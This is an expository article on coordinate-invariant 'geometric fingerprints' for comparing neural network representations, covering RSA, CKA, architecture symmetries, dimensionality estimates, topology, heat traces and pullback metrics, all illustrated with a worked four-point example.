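# Coordinate-free geometric fingerprints of neural network representations

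## Why a representation's coordinates are arbitrary

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of learned weights, usually applies a simple nonlinear function to each result, and passes the new list on. The list a layer produces for one input is the network's representation of that input at that layer, and each number in it is the activation of one unit. Researchers compare representations to find out what a network has learned, whether two separately trained networks have learned similar things, and how closely the representations in artificial networks resemble recorded brain activity.

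Comparing two networks' activations number by number does not work, because there is no reason to expect unit 17 in one network to correspond to unit 17 in another. The axes that describe a layer's activations can also often change without changing the network's output. Geometric methods therefore compare which inputs lie close together in a layer and which lie far apart. The two most common methods are representational similarity analysis (RSA), which came from neuroscience and correlates two tables of distances, and centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two tables of inner products.

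### Three matrices

In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of comparison methods, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) collect a layer's activations in an n by d representation matrix, X. The matrix has one row for each of the n inputs and one column for each of the layer's d units.

The activation matrix X yields two square tables, each with a row and a column for every input. In the Gram matrix, G = XXᵀ, the entry for inputs i and j is their inner product, found by multiplying each unit's activations on the two inputs and summing over the units. The dissimilarity matrix, or RDM, holds the distance between every pair of inputs. If this is the straight-line distance, it can be computed from G, because the squared distance between i and j equals Gᵢᵢ + Gⱼⱼ − 2Gᵢⱼ. For n inputs, both tables are n by n regardless of the number of units, so an analyst can compare a layer of 512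 units with a layer of 4,096, as long as both networks received the same inputs.

### One function, two geometries

If the next layer is linear with weights W, it computes XW. For any invertible d by d matrix A, replacing X with XA and W with A⁻¹W leaves the layer's output unchanged for every input, because (XA)(A⁻¹W) = XW.

For example, suppose a layer with two units represents four inputs, a, b, c and d, as (1,0), (0,1), (−1,0) and (0,−1). A second network stretches the first axis by 3, so the same inputs are at (3,0), (0,1), (−3,0) and (0,−1). Its readout, the map from the representation to the output, divides the first coordinate by 3 and then applies the first network's readout. If the first network's readout is twice the first coordinate plus the second, both networks output 2, 1, −2 and −1. No test of inputs and outputs could distinguish the two networks, but the distances and inner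 products between their representations of the inputs differ.

| Pair of inputs | Distance, first network | Distance, second network | Inner product, first network | Inner product, second network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a–b, b–c, c–d, d–a | √2 ≈ 1.41 | √10 ≈ 3.16 | 0 | 0 |
| a–c | 2 | 6 | −1 | −9 |
| b–d | 2 | 2 | −1 | −1 |

In the first network the inputs form a square, and d is the input farthest from b. In the second they form a long rhombus, and d is the input nearest to b.

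Cosine similarity, the inner product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, also changes. The cosines between these four points, measured from the origin, stay at 0 or −1 because the points lie on the axes and a stretch along an axis does not turn them. But for a fifth input at (1,1), the cosine with a would rise from 0.71 to 0.95, and the cosine with b would fall from 0.71 to 0.32. The angles at the corners of the figure change too. The two sides that meet at a form a right angle in the first network (cosine 0) and an angle of 37 degrees in the second (cosine 0.8).

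A *geometric fingerprint* is any number, matrix or profile computed from a representation that stays the same under a stated set of coordinate changes. Whether a quantity is a fingerprint therefore depends on the set. The RDM is a fingerprint under rotations, which preserve every distance, but not under the stretch above. The rank of X (the number of independent directions that the inputs span) is 2 in both networks, and no invertible linear map changes it. Some useful measures are intentionally not fingerprints. The preprint *Geometric Stability* (2026), for example, starts from the fact that two representations can have identical geometry over all inputs but distribute it differently across their units.

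### From permutations to arbitrary linear maps

Klabunde and colleagues list the sets of coordinate changes that measures commonly ignore.

| Coordinate change | Operation on X | Distances | Cosines | Effect on the four points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation of units | reorder the columns | same | same | swaps the two axes |
| Rotation or reflection | XQ, where QQᵀ = I | same | same | turns or flips the square |
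| Uniform scaling | aX, where a > 0 | all multiplied by a | same | enlarges or shrinks the square |
| Any invertible linear map | XA | change | change | turns the square into a parallelogram |

Every permutation is one of the rotations and reflections that the matrix Q covers. Uniform scaling is a separate kind of change, and the invertible linear maps include everything above them in the table. The set can also include shifts, which add the same vector to every input's representation. Shifts preserve distances but change cosines, and many measures first remove them by subtracting each column's mean.

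Rotations preserve the geometry because they leave the Gram matrix unchanged, since (XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ. For a general A, the Gram matrix becomes XAAᵀXᵀ, so the effect of the change of coordinates on the geometry depends only on AAᵀ. In the four-point example, AAᵀ is a diagonal matrix with entries 9 and 1.

### What real architectures permit

A⁻¹ can cancel A whenever a linear map directly follows the representation, but this adds A to the network as an extra step. Making the same change by altering only the existing weights is a stricter requirement. It is possible only if applying A after the nonlinear function between two weight matrices gives the same result as applying some linear map before it.

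In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) identified, for several activation functions, every invertible matrix A that has a partner B such that applying A before the nonlinearity gives the same result as applying B after it. With no nonlinearity, every invertible matrix qualifies. For the sigmoid, an S-shaped function, only permutations qualify. For ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero, the qualifying matrices are permutations combined with a positive rescaling of each unit. Rescaling is allowed because ReLU(3z) = 3·ReLU(z), so the next layer can undo it by dividing by 3. The stretch in the four-point example is a rescaling of this kind.

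Later layers cannot always undo a rotation applied before a ReLU. For example, a half-turn moves input a from (1,0) to (−1,0) and input b from (0,1) to (0,−1). ReLU then maps both to (0,0), so no later layer can separate them. Without the half-turn, ReLU leaves a and b unchanged.

Godfrey and colleagues also tried this on a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They transformed the weights of one layer, froze the network up to that point and retrained the later layers for 50 epochs. A random permutation with positive rescaling reduced accuracy much less than a random rotation did, as expected from the algebra.

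The exact symmetries of a network depend on its components, and *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) catalogues them. A tanh layer allows a change of sign in any unit. In each attention head of a transformer, any invertible map can act on the queries if a compensating map acts on the keys, because only the inner products between queries and keys matter. For ReLU networks, the known list of symmetries is not always complete. For instance, a unit that never switches on outputs zero under many different weights that no permutation or rescaling connects.

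Most analyses of transformers use the residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds its result. Whether its coordinates are arbitrary depends on the normalisation. RMSNorm, which many open language models use, divides the vector by its root-mean-square size and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. Rotation does not change a vector's size, so without the gains, rotating before or after RMSNorm gives the same result. *SliceGPT* (2024) uses this to rotate the activations between components and undo the rotation in the next one, with no effect on the output. As the preprint *ARO* (2026) points out, the embeddings, all the layers and the output head must share the same rotation. LayerNorm, an older alternative, first subtracts the mean over coordinates, which singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal. According to the preprint *Output-aware Residual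 Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026), arbitrary rotations become possible only after one rewrites such a network in RMSNorm form.

Leaving the gains in place considerably restricts the allowed coordinate changes. In the preprint *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, Sweeney (2026) proves that an RMSNorm transformer whose gains distinguish the coordinates then permits only permutations and sign changes of individual coordinates. A LayerNorm transformer permits permutations and a single sign change of the whole vector. In a numerical check on seven models, random changes from the permitted sets moved the raw output scores by at most 0.00013. Changing the signs of coordinates independently in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, moved them by as much as 105.8.

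The exact symmetries of a ReLU layer include per-unit rescaling but not general rotation, and the reverse is true of a residual stream with its gains absorbed. Neither allows all invertible linear maps, which are available only where a linear map follows directly and the analyst may insert a matrix in between.

### The price of wide invariance

A similarity index that ignores every invertible linear map cannot distinguish between full-rank representations of the same width once the layer has at least as many units as there are inputs. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proved this in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. Let s be a similarity index for which s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) for every invertible A. If X and Y have the same width and both have rank n, where n is the number of inputs, then s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z) for every Z.

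To prove this, suppose the layer in the example had four units for its four inputs. A full-rank X is then an invertible 4 by 4 matrix, and A = X⁻¹Y turns X into Y. Applying A does not change the index, so the index cannot distinguish X from Y. If there are more units than inputs, we can add rows to both matrices to make them square and invertible, and the same argument applies.

If the columns of X are independent, the projection matrix P = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ captures everything about X that stays the same under all invertible maps, namely the space that the columns span. Both two-unit networks give the same P, with ½ on the diagonal, −½ for the pairs a–c and b–d, and 0 elsewhere. This shows that a and c lie opposite each other. But when the columns span all n dimensions, P is the identity matrix, whatever the network has learned.

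The condition is easy to meet. Kornblith and colleagues note that some convolutional networks have layers with more units than there are examples in the training set. For a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, a common width in language models, such an index could distinguish one full-rank representation from another only with more than 4,096 inputs.

They recommend an index that is invariant to rotation, reflection and uniform scaling, but not to other linear maps. Besides the theorem, they argue that training treats stretches and rotations differently. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, learns first along the directions in which the data vary most, so a stretch changes the course of learning. A fixed rotation of the activations does not change the distribution of possible training runs, provided that the initial weights are random with no preferred direction. They also found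 that networks trained from different random starting points develop similar large principal components, the directions of greatest variation. This similarity would be hard to explain if scale were purely a convention.

This recommendation leaves a problem that no index fully solves. Any invertible matrix is a rotation or reflection, then a separate stretch of each axis, then another rotation or reflection. An index that ignores both rotations and per-unit rescaling must therefore ignore every invertible map, and the theorem applies to it. To avoid this, a rotation-invariant index must change under some rescalings that a ReLU network permits exactly, including the factor of 3 in the four-point example. Godfrey and colleagues instead designed versions of CKA and of Procrustes distance (the mismatch left after the best rotation) that ignore ReLU's permutations and rescalings but not general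 rotations.

### How far the geometry can move

Kornblith and colleagues treat how far a representation is stretched along each direction as information, while Cain (2026), in the single-author preprint *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, treats it as a convention. To measure how much this convention can affect cosines and nearest neighbours, Cain trained a network, multiplied one hidden layer by an invertible matrix and the final classifier by the inverse, and compared both measures before and after.

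The first test used a two-layer fully connected network on a small set of handwritten digits. The predictions agreed on every test input, and the raw scores differed by at most 0.000015, which is rounding error. But the cosine between two inputs' representations changed by 0.13 on average. The second test used a small convolutional network with 68% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the average change was 0.05.

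In both networks, the lists of ten nearest neighbours before and after had a Jaccard index of 0.72. Cain describes this as a change in about 28% of the neighbours, which is too high. The Jaccard index is the number of shared neighbours divided by the number of distinct inputs across both lists, so a value of 0.72 corresponds to roughly 8.4 shared neighbours out of ten.

Cain then varied the strength of the transformation, measured by its condition number, the ratio of its largest stretch to its smallest. A rotation has condition number 1, and the stretch in the four-point example has 3. At 1, the cosines on CIFAR-10 did not change, and the distortion grew as the condition number increased. At 20, the average cosine changed by 0.08, the Jaccard index fell to 0.63, and 37% of inputs had a different nearest neighbour, though the predictions were still identical.

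The algebra guarantees that the predictions stay the same, so the empirical findings are the sizes of the geometric changes. These sizes depend on matrices that Cain chose and inserted by hand. The experiments therefore show how far the geometry could change without changing the output, but they don't measure how much it varies between networks produced by ordinary training. Cain also acknowledges that the models are small and that a transformer's residual pathways and normalisation may restrict the available transformations.

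### Fixing the coordinates

One remedy for arbitrary coordinates is to agree on a standard choice. Cain proposes whitening, which means computing the covariance matrix Σ of the activations and multiplying the activations by Σ^(−1/2), so that they vary equally in every direction. In the four-point example, the first network's covariance matrix has ½ in both diagonal entries and the second's has 4½ and ½, and whitening maps both networks' activations to the same square, with corners at distance √2 from the origin. In general, though, whitening determines the coordinates only up to a rotation, because rotating a cloud that has equal variance in every direction leaves those variances equal.

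However, whitening has the same limitation as other widely invariant methods. A rotation-invariant index applied to whitened data is invariant to all invertible linear maps, so the theorem of Kornblith and colleagues applies to it. If a full-rank layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, whitening with a Σ estimated from those inputs alone makes them all equidistant. Estimating Σ from a much larger sample avoids that collapse, but whitening still gives weak directions the same weight as strong ones. In Cain's digits network, the variances ranged from about 0.015 to 36.6, so whitening magnifies the weakest direction roughly fifty-fold relative to the strongest. Whether that uncovers structure or amplifies noise depends on what the weak directions represent, which cannot be determined from the covariance matrix.

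Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, another preprint, start from the same freedom but choose an inner product by a different criterion. They model each representation as a sum of a few directions, called atoms, drawn from a large set, and look for the inner product that makes different atoms perpendicular and equally long. If the atoms are the columns of a matrix D, and there are exactly as many atoms as units, the only such inner product of u and v, up to a constant factor, is uᵀ(DDᵀ)⁻¹v.

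In the first network of the four-point example, the atoms can be (1,0) and (0,1), which makes DDᵀ the identity. In the second network, the atoms become (3,0) and (0,1), and the new inner product divides the first coordinate's contribution by 9, so the four points form a square again. The new inner product recovers the original geometry after any invertible map, because the map transforms the atoms along with the representations.

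Here the atomic inner product gives the same result as whitening. The two inner products coincide if the amounts of each atom are uncorrelated and equally large on average, because the covariance matrix is then proportional to DDᵀ. The inner products differ when some atoms occur far more often or more strongly than others. In that case whitening equalizes the variance, while the atomic inner product equalizes only the atoms themselves and preserves the larger contribution of common atoms.

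That property is attractive to anyone who thinks the strong directions are strong for a reason, but it depends on having the right atoms. Hu and colleagues obtain them from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild the activations from a few active directions at a time. In practice the atoms outnumber the units, so they can be only approximately perpendicular. Hu and colleagues scored how well the atoms remain distinguishable on Wikipedia text in the language model Gemma2-2B, and the scores ranged from 39 to 99.8 out of 100 across five types of autoencoder. Two analysts with different autoencoders could therefore get different inner products for the same layer.

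## Summarising one model's geometry from a fixed set of inputs

An analyst can avoid choosing standard coordinates by computing quantities that do not depend on the coordinates. The simplest use only the positions of a fixed list of inputs in a layer of one model. Summaries built from derivatives also measure how a representation moves when an input changes slightly.

### The spectrum and the participation ratio

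The eigenvalues of a layer's covariance matrix, together called the spectrum, are the variances of the layer's activations along the principal components. Rotating the activations turns the components but leaves the spectrum unchanged. Shifting the activations also leaves it unchanged, because the covariance is computed after subtracting the mean. Scaling them uniformly by a factor a multiplies every eigenvalue by a².

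The participation ratio turns the spectrum into a soft count of the directions in which the activations vary:

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

If D of the eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the participation ratio is D. Adding a tiny nonzero eigenvalue would raise the rank by 1 but barely change the participation ratio. Uniform scaling cancels out of the formula.

In the four-point example, the square has eigenvalues ½ and ½, so its participation ratio is 1²/½ = 2. The stretched copy has eigenvalues 4½ and ½, which give 5²/20.5 ≈ 1.22. The two networks produce identical outputs, so the drop from 2 to 1.22 does not reflect a change in what the network computes.

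The ratio also depends on how many inputs the analyst uses. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, treat the recorded inputs and units as random samples from much larger populations. If all the inputs have representations of about the same length, and so do all the units, the measured ratio approximately follows

1/PR(measured) ≈ 1/(number of inputs) + 1/(number of units) + 1/PR(true).

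If the true value is 50, measuring it with 200 inputs and 100 units would give about 29. The term for units matters mostly in neuroscience, where electrodes reach only some of the cells in a brain region. In an artificial network, the analyst can record every unit, so only the inputs are in short supply.

The term for inputs comes from the ratio's denominator, which is in effect an average of squared inner products over all pairs of inputs. These include each input paired with itself, and the squared inner products of these self-pairs are large whatever the dimensionality. With few inputs, self-pairs make up a large share of the pairs, so they inflate the denominator and lower the ratio. The corrected estimator of Chun and colleagues averages only over products with distinct inputs and distinct units.

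They tried the correction on the language model Llama 3, using up to 483 sentences in each of nine languages. With only a tenth of the sentences, the uncorrected ratio was far too low, though it still showed the same overall pattern across layers, rising towards the middle of the network and then falling. The correction needs at least four inputs and is unreliable near that minimum. For the square's four inputs, it gives 3, which is more than the number of coordinates. But if those four inputs are the only ones of interest, no sampling is involved and the exact answer is 2.

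Noise, by contrast, raises the ratio. The preprint *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) measures the dimensionality of a table in which each row is one token's activations averaged over several contexts (a token is a word or a piece of one). The error in each average is about equally large in every direction, so it adds the same amount to every eigenvalue. For example, adding 1 to both eigenvalues of the stretched copy would raise its ratio from 1.22 to 1.51. The variance of a token's activations between contexts differed by a factor of 700 across the preprint's random seeds, so the uncorrected ratio could rank models by their noise. To correct for this, the preprint splits the contexts into two halves, whose errors are independent, and computes the ratio from the covariance between the halves.

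### Intrinsic dimension

Points spread evenly around a circle have a participation ratio of 2, but one number, the angle, is enough to locate each of them. The intrinsic dimension is this smaller count, the number of variables needed to describe a position on the surface or curve where the points lie. A popular way to estimate it is the two-nearest-neighbour method, or TwoNN, which Facco and colleagues introduced in 2017. In its simplest form it has three steps:

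1. For each input, find the distance r₁ to its nearest neighbour and the distance r₂ to its second nearest.
2. Take the natural logarithm of the ratio r₂/r₁.
3. Average these logarithms over all inputs. The estimate is 1 divided by the average.

To see why this works, suppose the points around an input are spread evenly over a patch of dimension D, and let r₁ and r₂ be the distances to its first and second neighbours. Given r₂, the first neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius r₂. A ball with 1/m the radius has 1/m^D the volume, so the ratio r₂/r₁ exceeds m with probability m^(−D). The average logarithm of the ratio is therefore 1/D.

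Rotations, shifts and uniform scaling leave the ratios unchanged. Other invertible linear maps don't change the true dimension, but they can reorder neighbours and so change the estimate from a finite sample. TwoNN needs many irregularly spaced points, so it fails on the four-point example. In the square, every input has two equally near neighbours, so all the logarithms are 0 and there is no finite estimate. In the stretched copy, the estimate is 4.4, even though the points lie in a plane.

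TwoNN is also sensitive to noise, which spreads points in every direction and has the most effect at the short distances the method uses. Chun and colleagues added noise to synthetic data of known dimension and found that TwoNN's estimates were much too high. Their alternative computes the corrected participation ratio within a small ball around each input and averages the results. With a noise correction based on two noisy copies of the data, it recovered the true dimension as the balls shrank. The alternative requires more computation, and every ball must contain at least four points.

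### Counting clusters and loops

A line and a circle both have intrinsic dimension 1. Persistent homology distinguishes them by counting clusters and loops at every distance threshold. At each threshold, it connects every pair of inputs within that distance of each other and fills in a triangle wherever three inputs are all connected. A cluster is a connected group of inputs, and a loop is a closed path of connections around a gap that the filled triangles do not cover. The method records the thresholds at which each cluster or loop appears and disappears. Analysts usually treat features that last over a wide range of thresholds as part of the shape and short-lived ones as accidents of sampling.

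| Distance threshold | Square | Stretched copy |
|---|---|---|
| below 1.41 | 4 clusters | 4 clusters |
| 1.41 to 2 | 1 cluster, 1 loop | 4 clusters |
| 2 to 3.16 | 1 cluster | 3 clusters |
| 3.16 and above | 1 cluster | 1 cluster |

In the square, the sides connect at 1.41 and form a loop, which closes when the diagonals connect at 2. In the stretched copy, the short diagonal b–d is already connected when the sides connect at 3.16, so two triangles fill in at once and no loop appears.

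Rotations and shifts leave every threshold unchanged, and uniform scaling multiplies them all by the same factor. An invertible linear map cannot create or remove a loop in a continuous curve, since it turns a circle into an ellipse. The loop vanished in the stretched copy because four points are too few to show that a long, narrow outline is hollow. With forty points along each outline, the loop would appear in both networks.

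Neuroscientists have used these methods to find shapes in brain activity. *The topology and geometry of neural representations* (Lin and Kriegeskorte, 2024) cites one study that found a sphere in the activity of the primary visual cortex, and another that found a torus, the surface of a doughnut, in that of grid cells, which track an animal's location. The methods are hard to scale because the number of possible triangles grows with the cube of the number of inputs. The Geometry Score, a 2018 measure that compares datasets by their number of loops, therefore works on many small random subsets.

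### Random walks on a neighbour graph

A count of holes describes only the global shape of the data. For a summary that also covers local structure, Tsitsulin, Munkhoeva and colleagues (2019), in *The Shape of Data*, proposed the multi-scale intrinsic distance, or IMD. Its first step is to link each input to its five nearest neighbours. From the resulting graph they compute the normalised Laplacian, a matrix that describes how heat, or a random walker, spreads along the links. If its eigenvalues are λ₁, λ₂ and so on, the heat trace at time t is

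h(t) = e^(−tλ₁) + e^(−tλ₂) + …

h(t) equals the sum, over all inputs, of the probability that a random walker who starts at that input is there at time t. At short times the walker stays near its starting input, so h(t) depends on local structure. As t grows, h(t) approaches the number of separate pieces in the graph.

With four points, we can use two neighbours for each point instead of five. The links in the square's graph are then its four sides, and its eigenvalues are 0, 1, 1 and 2. The stretched copy's graph also has the link b–d, and its eigenvalues are 0, 1, 4/3 and 5/3. At t = 1, the heat trace is 1.87 for the square and 1.82 for the stretched copy.

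The curve h(t) is the fingerprint of one model. IMD compares two models by multiplying their curves by e^(−2(t + 1/t)) and taking the largest difference between the results. This weight is greatest at t = 1 and almost zero outside the range from 0.1 to 10, so in practice the score reflects medium scales, despite the "multi-scale" in IMD's name. The weighting also makes the score a lower bound on a distance between the two underlying shapes.

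IMD is unaffected by rotations, shifts, uniform scaling and any other change of coordinates that leaves the lists of neighbours unchanged. It also does not require matching inputs, and Tsitsulin and colleagues used it to compare word vectors from languages with different vocabularies. However, the graph discards the actual distances, so a cluster could move twice as far away without changing the score, as long as every point kept the same five neighbours.

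### A dissimilarity matrix with less detail

The RDM keeps every distance and the identity of every input. Lin and Kriegeskorte argue that some of this detail is unhelpful, because the smallest distances are mostly noise, and extra distance matters little once two inputs can be reliably distinguished. Their transform sets distances below a lower threshold l to 0 and distances above an upper threshold u to 1, and replaces any distance d in between with (d − l)/(u − l).

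For the stretched copy, thresholds of l = 2 and u = 4 give 0 for b–d, 0.58 for each side and 1 for a–c. If l is 0 and u is the largest distance, the transform only rescales the RDM. If l and u are nearly equal, the transformed RDM shows only which inputs are neighbours. Another variant connects only the pairs closer than u and measures the shortest path between inputs along these connections. Inputs a and c are not directly connected, so their shortest path goes through b or d and has length 1.16.

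In their experiments, Lin and Kriegeskorte replaced the distances with ranks and set the thresholds as percentiles, which makes the table invariant to uniform scaling as well as rotations and shifts. They trained ten copies of a nine-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 from different random starting points and recorded each layer's response to 62 images. They then tried to identify a layer in one copy by finding the layer with the most similar table, averaged over the other nine copies. They ran the same test on eight brain regions in scans of 24 people.

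Tables that kept mostly neighbour relations performed about as well as tables that kept most of the geometry, which means much of the detail in an RDM is unnecessary for this task. But when Lin and Kriegeskorte added a lot of noise to the networks' distances, the tables that kept more of the geometry did better, which counts against the argument that discarding detail protects against noise. In the brain data, tables that distinguished only the very closest neighbours did worse than the others. The shortest-path variant has another weakness, because the path between two inputs depends on which other inputs are on the list.

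### Relative representations

Moschella and colleagues (2023) describe each input by its cosine similarity to a fixed set of reference inputs, called anchors. With k anchors, every input becomes a list of k numbers, whatever the width of the layer, and lists from two models can be compared directly if both use the same anchors. One purpose is to let a component trained on one model's lists work with another model's.

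Relative representations use cosines, so they discard the length of each vector. Rotating or uniformly scaling all the vectors does not change these representations, but shifts and most other linear maps do. With a and b as anchors, the stretch in the earlier example changes the list of cosines for the fifth input, at (1,1), but not the lists for the original four.

The choice of anchors determines what the method can detect. If a is the only anchor, b and d both get a cosine of 0 and become indistinguishable, even though they lie on opposite sides of the square. If every input is an anchor, the result is the full table of cosines.

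### The months as a test case

Engels and colleagues (2025) and others found that language models' activations for the months of the year form a circle, in calendar order. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives this shape from how often words occur near each other.

The derivation concerns word embedding models, which learn one fixed vector for each word. Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability that words i and j occur close together in a text, and Pᵢ the overall probability of word i. The quantity

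Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

is positive if the words occur together more often than chance would predict. Earlier work showed that the Gram matrix of the learned vectors approximates M. Karkada and colleagues assume that, for two months, M depends only on the interval between them. January and March then have the same value as June and August, and each row of the table is the previous row shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of any such matrix are sine and cosine waves.

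The principal components of the months therefore come in pairs. The first pair completes one cycle over the year, the second completes two, and so on. In Wikipedia, M decays roughly exponentially with the interval, at a rate set by a constant σ. In the limit of many evenly spaced words, the amplitude of the nth pair is proportional to √(2σ/(1 + σ²π²n²)), so the slowest wave is the largest. The first two components trace a circle, and the faster waves add ripples in other directions.

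These ripples inflate the participation ratio, which is 2 for a perfect circle but at least 4.6 for twelve months that follow this theory, even though the months lie on a one-dimensional loop. TwoNN is also unreliable here, because evenly spaced months have two equally near neighbours, as in the square. Persistent homology detects the loop, though the ripples make it less prominent. On a perfect circle of twelve points, the loop disappears at 3.3 times the threshold at which it appears, compared with at most 1.7 times when the ripples are present.

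These three summaries and the heat trace don't depend on which input is which, so they can't show whether the months are in the right order. To detect calendar order, and not just a loop, an analyst needs a summary that keeps the inputs' identities, such as the RDM or relative representations.

Karkada and colleagues found the predicted circle of months in word embeddings trained on English Wikipedia and in the activations of the language model Gemma 2 2B. The main exception was May, whose word embedding was out of place because "may" is also a verb, so they left it out when computing the principal components. In Gemma, the prompt made clear that the word was a month, and the problem disappeared.

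The circle also remained when all the information about which months occur together was removed, because many other words are seasonal. "Ski", for instance, occurs more often with December than with August. A handful of such words was enough to recover the order of the months, but number words were not.

The proof applies only to word embeddings. It also assumes that M has no negative eigenvalues, which is false for the Wikipedia data. Karkada and colleagues say this is why their theory predicts the relative sizes of the waves better than the absolute sizes. The agreement with Gemma suggests that the same statistics shape larger models, but the theory doesn't explain how a transformer uses context to move May into its place.

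## Measuring how a representation bends as the input changes

Summaries based on a fixed list of inputs cannot distinguish two layers that match on those inputs but respond differently to the inputs in between. An analyst who has the network's weights can also compute how the activations change when an input changes slightly, and build fingerprints from those changes.

### The pullback metric

Let J be the matrix of derivatives of a layer's activations with respect to the input, with a row for each unit and a column for each input coordinate. When the input moves by a small step v, the activations move by approximately Jv, and the squared length of that movement is vᵀJᵀJv. The matrix G = JᵀJ is the *pullback metric*. It gives the lengths of small input steps and the angles between them, as measured in the layer's activations. In a nonlinear network, J and G change from one input to the next.

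Changing coordinates from X to XA replaces J with AᵀJ, so G becomes JᵀAAᵀJ. If A is a rotation, AAᵀ = I, so G stays the same. A general stretch changes G, just as it changes the Gram matrix.

In the four-point example, suppose the inputs a, b, c and d are points in a plane, at (1,0), (0,1), (−1,0) and (0,−1), and the first network's layer simply copies them. The second network's layer triples the first coordinate. A third network's layer doubles the first coordinate and then applies tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. G is diagonal for all three layers. The table gives its two diagonal entries and the *volume element*, √det G, the factor by which the layer magnifies a small area around an input.

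| Layer | Activations | G at the centre (0,0) | G at input a | Volume element at the centre | Volume element at a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (x₁, x₂) | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | (3x₁, x₂) | 9, 1 | 9, 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Third | (tanh 2x₁, x₂) | 4, 1 | 0.02, 1 | 2 | 0.14 |

The third layer puts a and c at (0.96,0) and (−0.96,0), so every distance among the four inputs is within 4% of its value in the square, and the RDMs of the first and third layers are nearly the same. But the third layer doubles small horizontal distances near the centre and shrinks them to a seventh of their length near a and c, which gathers inputs into a group on each side.

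The second layer's volume element is three times the first's at every input. In general, if a layer has no more units than the input has coordinates, an invertible linear map of the activations multiplies the volume element by the same constant at every input, so it cannot move the peaks. (With fewer units than coordinates, det G is 0, and the volume element is instead the square root of the product of G's nonzero eigenvalues.) With more units than coordinates, the factor can vary between inputs.

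### Magnification near decision boundaries

In 1999, Amari and Wu proposed improving support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, by magnifying the input space near the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. In *Neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision boundaries* (2023), Zavatone-Veth, Yang and colleagues tested whether ordinary training also magnifies this region in neural networks.

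They first proved that in an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer and random weights, the volume element depends only on the length of the input vector. Such an untrained network therefore has no special magnification along a boundary. They then trained networks with 5, 20 or 250 hidden units to separate points on either side of a sine wave. During training, peaks in the volume element formed near the wave, although five units were too few to trace its shape. In a network with three hidden layers, the contrast between high and low magnification grew with depth.

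The space of images has too many dimensions to map in full, so Zavatone-Veth and colleagues blended the pixels of two or three images and measured the volume element at each blend. In a network with one hidden layer trained on handwritten digits, it was largest near the middle of the path from a 7 to a 6, roughly where the predicted digit changed. They found the same pattern between a horse and a frog in ResNet-34, a 34-layer convolutional network with 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The volume element was largest where several decision boundaries met, and it was also large at boundaries the network had misplaced. It did not increase in this way between three correctly classified images of the same class.

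The last hidden layer of this ResNet has 512 units, fewer than the 3,072 pixel values in each image, so no invertible linear change of that layer's coordinates could have moved the peaks. This is consistent with the theorem of Kornblith and colleagues, because the theorem covers measures computed from activations on a finite list of inputs, while the volume element also uses derivatives.

Among networks trained without labels, those trained with Barlow Twins magnified areas near the boundaries of a classifier fitted afterwards, but those trained with SimCLR showed no clear pattern. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues suspect this is because SimCLR normalises its features, which may make straight-line distance the wrong measure. Blended images are also unrealistic, although ambiguous digits from a generative model had larger volume elements on average than clean ones. It is still unclear whether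 magnification improves accuracy on new inputs, since too much could make a network oversensitive to small changes.

### Comparing two pullback metrics

The volume element reduces G to a single number. To compare the whole matrices of two networks, Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics for Neural Representations on Riemannian and Statistical Manifolds*, introduced metric similarity analysis, or MSA. At each input, MSA considers every direction in which the input could move and divides the squared length of the step in one network by its squared length in the other. If λmax and λmin are the largest and smallest of these ratios, the distance between the networks at that input is

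1 − √(λmin/λmax).

MSA averages this distance over the inputs, weighted by how common they are in the data. The result is 0 if the metrics agree everywhere up to a scale factor, and it approaches 1 as they differ more in how much they stretch some directions relative to others.

For the first and second layers in the table, the ratios are 1/9 and 1, so the distance is 2/3 at every input. For the first and third layers, the distance is 0.5 at the centre and 0.86 at a, and it averages 0.46 over inputs spread evenly from −1 to 1 on both axes. MSA therefore detects the bend, which the distances among the four inputs do not reveal. But it gives a larger average distance for the stretch, which the next layer can undo exactly, because MSA is invariant to rotations and uniform scaling but not to general linear maps.

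The formula also cancels any factor that multiplies G equally in all directions, even if the factor varies from input to input. If one network magnified the area near a boundary equally in every direction and another did not, the MSA distance between them could still be 0. If the inputs vary along a single curve, there is only one direction to compare, so the distance is always 0.

In their main test, Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino trained networks with one hidden layer to sort points in a square into classes. Small initial weights lead to "rich" learning, which reshapes the hidden layer around the task, while large ones lead to "lazy" learning, in which the hidden layer stays close to its random starting point. Rich and lazy networks were almost identical by Procrustes distance, but by MSA they were less similar than networks that learned in the same regime from different random seeds. When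 the networks also differed in the number of classes and the seed, MSA similarity fell steadily with each added difference. RSA did not recover this ordering, and neither did canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which compares representations after the best linear recombination of each.

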